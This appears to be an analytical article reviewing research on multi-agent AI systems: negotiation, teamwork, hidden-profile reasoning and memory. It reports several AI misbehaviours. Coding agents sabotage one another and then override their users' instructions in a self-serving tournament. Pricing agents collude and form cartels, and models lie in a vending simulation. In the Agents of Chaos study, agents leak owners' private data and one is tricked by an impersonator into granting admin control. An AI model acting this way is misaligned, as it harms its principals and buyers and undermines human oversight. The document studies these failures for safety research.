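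The source of Mythos 5's willingness to make peace is also unclear. The short LessWrong post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which has the same title as Anthropic's report, guesses that Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. If that is right and Mythos 5 trained mostly with other Claude models, it might be less willing to make peace with non-Claude models.

### Whom the tournament served

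In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict with a tournament that compared the application's performance in each language, and the winner took over the codebase. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent decided to propose a contest because it expected to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", or picking whichever measure favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

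*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. This is true, but at least two users were bound to lose however the run ended. Suppose each user gets 1 if the backend ends up in her language and 0 otherwise, and everyone gets 0 if the fight leaves it broken. Every outcome with a working backend in one of the three languages then has a total of 1 and is Pareto optimal. A tournament that Rust wins scores the same as a lockout in which the Go agent wins by force. Total welfare is a reason to prefer either one to an endless fight, but not to prefer the tournament to the lockout.

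A stricter standard is possible when goals are compatible. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who each give a separate task to their own coding agent, where the agents may not know about each other. It evaluates the final code against both users' requirements. An agent can't do well on this test by serving its own user at the other's expense, so it is a reasonable test of social alignment, at least among the users. No outcome of the migration experiment could pass it, because the goals there are incompatible and someone has to decide which one gives way, and on what grounds.

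In the tournament, the agents made the decision themselves, based on performance. Their users may have cared about something else. For example, if all three users worked for the same company and its staff only knew TypeScript, a slightly faster Rust backend could be a bad choice, and a short conversation would have revealed this. If they worked for three different companies, each company would presumably have wanted a chance to argue its case. The commentary says the agents took over the users' authority to decide whether the work was acceptable. It recommends an independent check on whether the result is what the user wanted, limits on resources, restricted access rights, and rules for when agents must stop and ask a person. The agents should not be able to renegotiate any of these.

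The people who use the application also have a stake in the outcome, although none of the agents represents them. They probably don't care which language the backend uses as long as it works, so for them the tournament was about as good as any other ending that left the service running, and much better than four hours of sabotage. The tournament served the Rust user and the application's users. The users of the other two agents could reasonably complain that they had no say, even if they would have accepted the result.

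Anthropic describes a trade-off in which people gain from giving agents more autonomy but lose some corrigibility and oversight. A truce that ends with a request for human help leaves the decision with the users but causes a delay. No person was there to answer in the experiment, so we don't know whether the losing agents would have accepted a human ruling as gracefully as they accepted the tournament, or whether the winner would have accepted a ruling against it.

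An earlier warning could at least have prevented the sabotage. *MPAC* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents that work for different people announce what they intend to do, and a coordinator program reports any overlap. In one demonstration, Alice's agent wants to fix a security flaw while Bob's wants to reorganize the same files, and both agents independently answer that the security fix should go first. With this protocol, the three migrating agents would have learned early that their goals conflicted, and would have had less reason to think the others were hostile. They would still have needed a way to choose a language, because the users who want Rust, Go and TypeScript can't all get what they want by taking turns, as Alice and Bob can.

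### Making agents more alike

Making agents more alike would not prevent all such conflicts. The three agents that fought over the backend were already copies of one model. Giving them the same goal as well would have ended the argument about languages, but agents with a common goal can still interfere with one another's work.

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents in each group ran on the same model, had the same goal and could talk on a forum. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because they stuck to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most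 of their changes and did much work on shared files. Making one agent the CEO didn't help much, and all the games were bad.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a similar problem during a project in Kimi Code, a coding tool from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One sub-agent wrote code for handling file permissions, and another wrote the tests for it. The code returned a number, but the tests expected text such as "755". The sub-agents had the same goal but no complete description of how their parts should fit together.

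Copies can work well together when they don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The Mythos Preview agents learned to specialize and found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently on assigned parts of the code. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the parts of the code that both sets of agents searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text.

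Copies of one model often make the same choice when left to choose for themselves. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of the 30 agents, which all started at the same time, named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

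Duplicate story titles are harmless, but that tendency can also lead every agent to make the same bad decision. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly hurt their rewards. Copies have good reason to cooperate, because if each knows that the other will do whatever it does, the only possible payoffs in the game from the first section are 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting. But being alike doesn't ensure that the agents will act on this reasoning.

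In Anthropic's job queue experiment, a more practical example, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent needed to be hostile for this to happen. If all the others send requests constantly, an agent that asks once a minute may never get a turn, so it has a reason to flood the system too. Agents that reason alike can all fall into this social dilemma.

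Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing such a system. It adds that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. The commentary recommends a fixed limit on each agent's requests, which would work even if the agents reached no agreement.

When the agents are sellers, buyers may be better off if the agents don't agree. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Each seller paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version, buyers go to whoever is cheapest, so sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to 10. But when the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.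 Even without direct communication, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic also counts the silent price matching as collusion. Matching prices doesn't prove collusion by itself, because sellers in full competition would also charge the same price. The harm to buyers depends on how far the matched price was above 10. The result still fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that differences between sellers can help buyers, but mixing models is not a reliable remedy, since Lee's most profitable market was mixed.

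Training also affects whether agents form cartels. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Anthropic's models formed cartels and lied. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. The behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either. He argues that developers will have to balance several risks, because agents that learn to cooperate may collude in secret, and those that learn to resist exploitation may start more fights and become harder to correct.

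Anderson also sees similarity as a danger for oversight. If something in a shared environment leads one copy of a model to misbehave, it may do the same to many others at once. He recommends using a different model, ideally from a different family, to monitor the agents, because a copy of the same model might be misled by the same thing.

All of Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claudes. That variety might reduce pileups like the one in the job queue, but it could also make truces harder to reach. Every migration run used three copies of one model, and a truce required all three to agree. A single Opus 4.6 agent might keep two Mythos 5 agents fighting, or the two might lock it out.

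## Agents of unequal skill in negotiations and teams

The three coding agents that fought over the backend were copies, so none could win by being more skilled. Agents that meet in practice will often differ in skill, if only because some principals pay for better models. Unequal skill can cause harm even if every agent is faithful to its principal. A weaker agent may accept a worse price, believe a lie that a stronger agent would have caught, or help outvote the only teammate who knows the answer. Most of the experiments below compare stronger and weaker models. None measures skill as the delegation game does, by how much of its possible payoff an agent gets.

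### Bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents of unequal strength trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an equal chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets took effect. The agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

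For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Because the agents chose whom to deal with, some of the price gap may come from Opus agents finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

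The employees with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They saw both sets of results without knowing which model had produced them, and 17 preferred Opus's results while 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also miss a real preference. Telling Haiku to bargain aggressively probably wouldn't have helped its users, since such instructions had no significant effect on prices or sales.

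The same thing happens with more expensive goods. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget. The baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the average price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one of those models lowered it by 7% to 14%. The sellers' costs stayed the same, so their profits fell by a larger percentage than their prices.

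The weaker models also made basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers with a generous budget told the seller how much they had and ended up paying more than the retail price.

Newer models are less likely to agree to a contract that gives one side an expected loss. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The weakest tier of models agreed to such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the flagship models in none. Two older models that don't reason at length before answering accounted for nearly all of these contracts.

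Within one company's models, the stronger negotiator still got more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, it got 52.3% of the surplus, the total gain from the deal. When the two switched roles, GPT-5-mini got only 35.2% as the buyer. All of these unequal pairs reached a deal, and the surplus was about as large as between equals. Unequal skill therefore moved money from one principal to the other without shrinking the total. This counts as a harm only if welfare depends on who gets the money as well as on the sum of payoffs. Most people would care who gets it if those who can't afford a strong agent kept losing to those who can.

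When models from different companies negotiated, their general ability was a poor predictor of which would win. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' flagships, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller. The agents' instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Each prompt stated how much both sides would lose from delay. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 26% when the seller was.

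Opening offers may explain part of the stronger models' advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that knew what the other side wanted modeled those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on opening offers. This fits a case from Project Deal in which Opus and Haiku sold the same lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for $60, and competing bidders pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35.

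### Spotting a dishonest source

Unlike a negotiator, an agent that is gathering information may not know that another party wants something different. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. The agent relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than AI models. Each scout reported on part of the world, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

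Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. One trusts every scout and averages their reports. The other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85 accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Over 12 decisions, that is about two mistakes for Mythos 5 and four or five for the Sonnet models. Newer models did better in general, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

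All the agents in this test had the same goal and the same reports, so their accuracy depended on skill. A principal with a weaker agent would suffer for it without having done anything wrong. The harm could also spread if the deceived agent repeats the lie to others, who may take it for independent confirmation.

The test is fairly easy because three honest scouts outnumber a single liar. Under the second policy, two liars working together could get an honest scout ignored.

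Anthropic warns that making agents generally more skeptical would make groups more likely to dismiss a single member who has the decisive fact. People avoid this by trusting selectively. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses with a stake in the case, but they also protect a lone witness. Agents have few equivalent safeguards and usually no reputation to lose. Anthropic says that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't act on this without prompting. A simple warning might therefore help, as long as it didn't make the agents distrust everyone.

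### Teams and their experts

Even agents with a common goal often fail to make good use of the one who knows most. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents three exercises that psychologists use with people. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student body president. A team's error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position.

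The researchers created an expert by giving one of four agents the information needed for a good ranking. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds, and the majority decided. In some runs, a prompt named the expert and told everyone to start from the expert's full ranking, to change it only for a clear reason, and not to compromise.

| Average error | Expert alone | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
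|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

By the paper's figures, teams that knew who the expert was had 59% to 82% more error than the expert alone. Naming the expert cut the excess error from 99% to 74% in the student president exercise but made almost no difference in the other two exercises. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself wasn't the problem. Pappu and colleagues report that human teams do match their expert once they know who it is.

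The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised between the expert's view and their teammates' views. In one moon exercise, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew had landed on the sunlit side and their suits regulated temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument and proposed moving the heater up to 8th place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams whose members proposed more compromises did significantly worse relative to their expert, and teams whose members deferred more did better. Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions. These are correlations from about 30 conversations per exercise, so they don't prove that compromise caused the worse results.

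Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert. When the agents knew who the expert was, the correlation between a team's size and its shortfall ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. Averaging the agents' rankings would have this effect. If the expert correctly ranks an item 12th and everyone else ranks it 4th, the average is 8th in a team of two, 6th in a team of four and 5th in a team of eight.

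In these exercises the expert had better information than its teammates, which is closer to a difference in memory scope than in skill. The agents also ran on small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. A second set of tests measures skill better because it combined four models, some much stronger than others. Each team answered 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. The expert changed from question to question, since a weaker model sometimes answers correctly where a stronger one doesn't.

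| Correct answers (%) | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

These results are less bleak than the paper's abstract, which reports losses of up to 41.1% even when teams know who the expert is. That figure is the gap between the last column and the teams that didn't know, on Humanity's Last Exam. For teams that did know, the largest gap is 24%, on the same benchmark. Those teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but they were told which member was most likely to be right about each question, which nobody could tell them in real use. Teams that weren't told this did slightly worse than their best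 member on four benchmarks and much worse on MATH-500. A user who asked only the best model would therefore have done at least as well and paid for far less computation.

### Dominance and compromise

Research on people suggests that stronger AI agents will dominate weaker ones. Carichon and colleagues cite studies in which groups relied too much on confident members and checked a leader's claims less carefully. When people compete for scarce resources, those who start with the most ability or power tend to pull further ahead. Carichon and colleagues expect similar hierarchies to form among AI agents and the resulting inequality to extend to their users.

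The bargaining results fit this prediction, but the team results contradict it. One reason is that in a price negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a stronger agent uses its skill against the weaker one. In a team with a common goal, the stronger agent has no reason to exploit anyone, and everyone does better if it gets its way.

How a group decides also matters. A deal requires both sides to agree, so bad negotiators can't outvote a good one. Pappu and colleagues' teams decided by majority, so an expert in a team of four always needed support from somebody who knew less.

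Both results could come from agents settling somewhere between the stated positions. In a negotiation, an agent can shift the midpoint by opening with a bolder offer. If a buyer offers $30, the midpoint is $45 when the seller asks for $60, but $35 when the seller asks for $40. An expert in a team can't shift the midpoint this way without giving a worse answer, and each extra non-expert pulls the compromise further from the truth. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

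Compromise also seems to limit how much the stronger side gains in bargaining. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, game theory predicts that a buyer will get about 13% of the surplus when the seller is much more patient, and 91% when the buyer is. The actual shares were 40% and 71%, so the agents gave the less patient side more than its bargaining position required. But a less skilled agent may not get the same leniency.

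Research on people may also overstate how easily a bad leader can take over a team of AI agents. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results got only slightly worse. But nobody introduced the saboteur as an expert, and agents might well defer to a saboteur with a good reputation.

Some groups could have both problems at once. The agents in the earthquake example share the task of delivering aid but disagree about who should get it first. If one knows much more about the roads, the others may only partly follow its advice on the route. If one is a much better negotiator, its principal may get more than a fair share of the supplies.

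### Equal access, disclosure and weighting

Giving everyone an equally good agent would only partly remedy unequal bargaining. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Even if everyone had the same model, a rich user could still run far more copies or connect them to better data. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available while access to the most valuable uses remains unequal.

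Even identical agents don't necessarily split the surplus equally. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 38% of it when two copies of GPT-5.2 negotiated and 91% when two copies of Qwen3-Max did.

A cheaper option is to guarantee a minimum standard. Liang and Xu recommend software that checks whether a contract would lose money before a weak agent can accept it. A hard spending limit would also have stopped the over-budget purchases in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. These checks would prevent the worst mistakes, but they wouldn't have closed the $27 gap in the price of the bike.

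People could also disclose how capable their agents are. This would at least have told the Haiku users in Project Deal that they were at a disadvantage. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability, though it warns that inequality between agents won't be easy to solve. It also points out that online platforms already have great power over their users and that agents could reduce that power. A person with a mediocre agent may still be better off than one who deals with a platform alone.

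A useful credential would need to measure an agent's results in a particular role, since a general capability score would have overrated Qwen3-Max as a seller. Disclosing credentials could help strong agents find weak ones to exploit. And if strong agents dealt only with each other, people with weak agents could lose access to the best trades.

In a team, disclosure means naming the expert. In the results above, this helped on four of the five benchmarks but hardly at all in two of the three ranking exercises. Agents may need a rule that gives the expert's opinion more weight. To stop overconfident or powerful members from taking over, Carichon and colleagues instead suggest giving every member's view equal weight, relying less on agents' ratings of their own competence, and bringing in outside judges. They also suggest training weaker agents to narrow the gap in ability.

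Which approach works better depends on the size of the skill gap. Suppose four agents vote on a yes-or-no question, their mistakes are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. Three of them are right 60% of the time.

| | Expert right 90% of the time | Expert right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| Always follow the expert | 90% | 70% |
| Follow the expert unless all three others disagree | 86.4% | 72% |

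A team should follow its expert if the expert is much more skilled than the other agents. If the gap is small, the team does best by giving the expert's opinion extra weight but letting the others overrule it when they all agree. Copies of one model would gain less from this because they often make the same mistakes.

Giving extra weight to the wrong agent can make a team do worse than equal voting. If the supposed expert is a saboteur that always answers wrongly, a team that follows it will never be right, while a team with equal votes will still be right 43% of the time. Pappu and colleagues found that a prompt telling agents to copy the expert cut the error in the moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, though the expert alone had an error of only 13.6. The same prompt would presumably make a team easier to sabotage.

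It would be safer to weight each agent by its record than by a label. Agents could then start with equal influence and lose it by being wrong. Ignoring a scout after two others have contradicted it is a crude version of this. But weighting by record works only if someone can check the answers and the agents remember who said what.

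## Groups in which each agent remembers only part of the facts

A team can weight its members by their track records only if someone has kept those records. Agents with the same goal and equal skill can still remember different facts, and as a result the group can make a bad decision even when its members together know everything they need.

### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985, when Stasser and Titus devised the hidden-profile task. Some facts go to everyone in the group, and these favor a wrong answer. Each member also gets facts that nobody else has, which favor the right answer when combined. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

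Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails there, though not the driveway. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

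| Agent | Fact that only this agent has |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A huge fire is blocking the supply truck |

The facts from agents 1 and 2 together imply that the bridge will flood, and those from agents 3 and 4 imply that there is a fire on the way to East Town, so North Hill is the right choice. But agent 3 has little reason to mention a truck, because it doesn't know that its fact and agent 4's together imply a fire. Similarly, an agent that sees only its own part of a harmful job may have no reason to refuse to do it.

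People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, members of human groups chose correctly 12.5% of the time before talking and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third for the agents. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of human studies, which found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

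Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random voting would have picked the right option 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so the other models did about as well as chance or worse.

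Anthropic concludes that performance on this task rises with a model's intelligence. In a broader test, however, Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its score as a lone agent reliably predicted how well its groups would do. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 hidden-profile tasks, and they ran it on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best groups, which used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did well alone, but its groups scored 75 percentage points lower.

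These models are older than Mythos 5, so greater ability may have started to help since then. Mythos 5 might also be ahead because something in its training makes agents more willing to bring up what they know. Anthropic's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because one model is far ahead and the rest are close together.

### Getting the facts into the discussion

The agents' main problem is that they don't mention the facts they have. In 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent state everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could usually combine the facts once they had heard them. In ordinary discussions, weaker models tended to agree on East Town before the relevant facts came up. The best models noticed when a point was new to them and asked what else the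 others knew.

Simple fixes helped less. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their accuracy on three tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, well short of 73.3%. Accuracy improved with longer discussions up to 15 rounds but fell at 20. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three and almost nothing in groups of seven, although only five tasks had groups that large. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

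A short protocol worked better. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favorite might be wrong. Before voting, each agent sums up the best evidence and the remaining doubts. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to 72.7%. The protocol takes little compute, and nobody has to know in advance which facts are missing. It may work less well for agents that each have thousands of pages of logs, because they would have to guess which one or two facts to mention.

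Hidden-profile tasks are also biased, because the facts that only one agent has are always the useful ones. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), a small model chose correctly 91% of the time when given only the unshared facts from HiddenBench, and 6% of the time when given only the shared ones. An agent could therefore do very well on these tasks by always siding with whoever says something new. The same habit would make it easy for the dishonest scout in Anthropic's other experiment to deceive it. A good score on a hidden-profile task is reassuring only if the agent can also reject a false claim made by a single agent.

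### Planning with separate observations

Agents can't always talk before they act. For example, two robots pushing a box together may lose time whenever they stop to exchange messages, so they need a plan that bases each robot's actions only on what that robot has seen. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding such a plan is far harder than planning for one agent. A journal version of the result had already appeared in 2002.

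All the agents in the model receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. The problem is to decide whether any plan reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps.

| Who acts | Difficulty | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that sees part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
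| Two or more agents that each see a different part | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial, probably doubly exponential |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Polynomial time is roughly what computer scientists consider manageable. Problems that take exponential time soon become impractical to solve as they grow, and those that take doubly exponential time do so much sooner.

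The proof uses a game in which two agents each see one randomly chosen square of a large board and put a tile on it. They avoid a penalty if the tiles obey certain rules. For example, tiles on neighboring squares must match, and if both agents see the same square, they must choose the same tile. The difficulty is that neither knows which square the other has seen, so to be sure of avoiding the penalty, they must agree in advance on a tile for every square, and these tiles must form a valid pattern across the whole board. A board with 1,024 squares on each side has over a million squares, although it takes only 40 bits to specify the two that the agents see. If one agent saw both squares, it could pick two tiles that fit.

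With three or more agents, the problem stays this hard even if their combined observations reveal the whole situation. Hidden-profile groups are similar in that their members together have all the facts they need. But if the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they could plan as a single agent and avoid the extra difficulty.

The theorem describes how hard it is to find the best plan in the worst case. Many real problems are easier, and a good plan is often enough. Still, the theorem rules out a general method that efficiently finds the best plan for any group with separate observations. Giving agents a common goal, however carefully, therefore leaves the hard problem of finding the best plan unsolved.

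### How long a record lasts

Memory also determines whether agents with different goals have a reason to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if δ, the value that agents put on the next round relative to this one, is at least one half. The general condition shows where memory comes in. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 in that example), R the payoff when both cooperate (3), and P the payoff when both defect (1). An agent that defects gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. Those losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) now, and they are at least as large as the gain when

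$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

That future loss depends on the partner keeping a record. If the partner keeps none, its later moves will be the same whatever the agent does now. Let V be the most the agent can earn from the next round on. The agent can get R + δV by cooperating and T + δV by defecting. T is larger than R, so defecting is better however patient the agent is.

A record that lasts for a while can be enough. Suppose that both agents retaliate for k rounds after a defection, then lose the record and go back to cooperating. Cooperation now pays if

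$$(R-P)(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^k) \;\ge\; T-R.$$

| Rounds that the record lasts | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None below 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Forever | 0.50 |

With these payoffs, most of the benefit comes from the first few rounds. Grim trigger can work with one round of memory, but the agents in the table cooperate again once the original offense drops out of their memory.

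Wiping both agents' memories at a known time is worse. If the wipe comes every midnight, a defection in the last round before midnight goes unpunished, so both agents defect then. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round that day. Perfectly rational agents would never cooperate, even if they met every day for years. Real language models may not reason this way, but an operator who clears agents' memories on a fixed schedule could remove their reason to treat one another well.

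Agents can benefit from cooperating under these conditions, but they will not necessarily cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, longer histories often made agents less forgiving.

### What a short memory should keep

Long-running agents usually can't work with their whole history at once, so their software cuts it down to a short memory that leaves some facts out. Imel and colleagues give an example of a supplier that passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and a memory that keeps only one of them could reverse a decision even though everything in it is true.

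To test different rules, the researchers wrote 60 decision problems, each with four agents, three options and 12 facts. Five facts supported the best option, three were true but pointed to a worse option, and four were irrelevant. They varied which facts all the agents knew and which only one knew, while keeping the text the same. A model then made the final decision from a memory about 60% as long as the full list of facts.

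| What the memory keeps | Correct with Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Correct with Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Facts picked at random | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| Facts that the fewest agents stated | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| Facts relevant to the decision | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| All facts, with no length limit | 73.1 | 72.6 |

Keeping the rarest facts was no better than picking facts at random. This rule works in a classic hidden profile, where the rare facts are the useful ones, but fails when the rare facts are misleading. On average, keeping relevant facts did about as well as keeping everything, but misleading facts are also relevant. In the classic hidden profile, even a perfect relevance filter scored 23 to 31 points lower than keeping the rarest facts. No simple rule of this kind is safe, because the result depends on whether the memory keeps more of the evidence for the right option than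 for the others.

The memories also listed which agents held each fact, which made decisions worse. In the classic hidden profile, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The models gave more weight to facts attributed to several agents, even though the researchers had simply given those agents the same fact. Names still help a team track who has been reliable, so recording where each agent got its information would be better than removing the names.

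The models in the table are small, but the same problems appeared in two larger DeepSeek models. In these tests, a script stated every fact. Better summaries can't recover facts that no agent mentions, and when the agents discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, a model that read the complete transcript did worse than one that read no notes.

### Agents of Chaos

Memory can also cause harm when the wrong person has access to it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos* with six agents that ran for two weeks in a live setting. Each had its own virtual machine, files that preserved its memory between conversations, and access to email and shared channels on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had different owners, but twenty AI researchers could message them and try to make them misbehave. The researchers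 looked for failures but did not measure how often they occurred.

Several agents gave their owners' information to other people. One refused to reveal its owner's Social Security number to a stranger, then handed over whole emails that contained it, along with bank details. The owner was fictional, but the agent didn't know that. Another agent gave someone a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Both agents retrieved the right messages but didn't properly consider who was entitled to see them, so the leaks weren't caused by bad memory.

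An agent can also have too little access to its earlier conversations. One agent became suspicious of a researcher, refused his requests and told him to go to its owner. The researcher then posed as the owner in a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. The agent accepted him as its owner, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative control.

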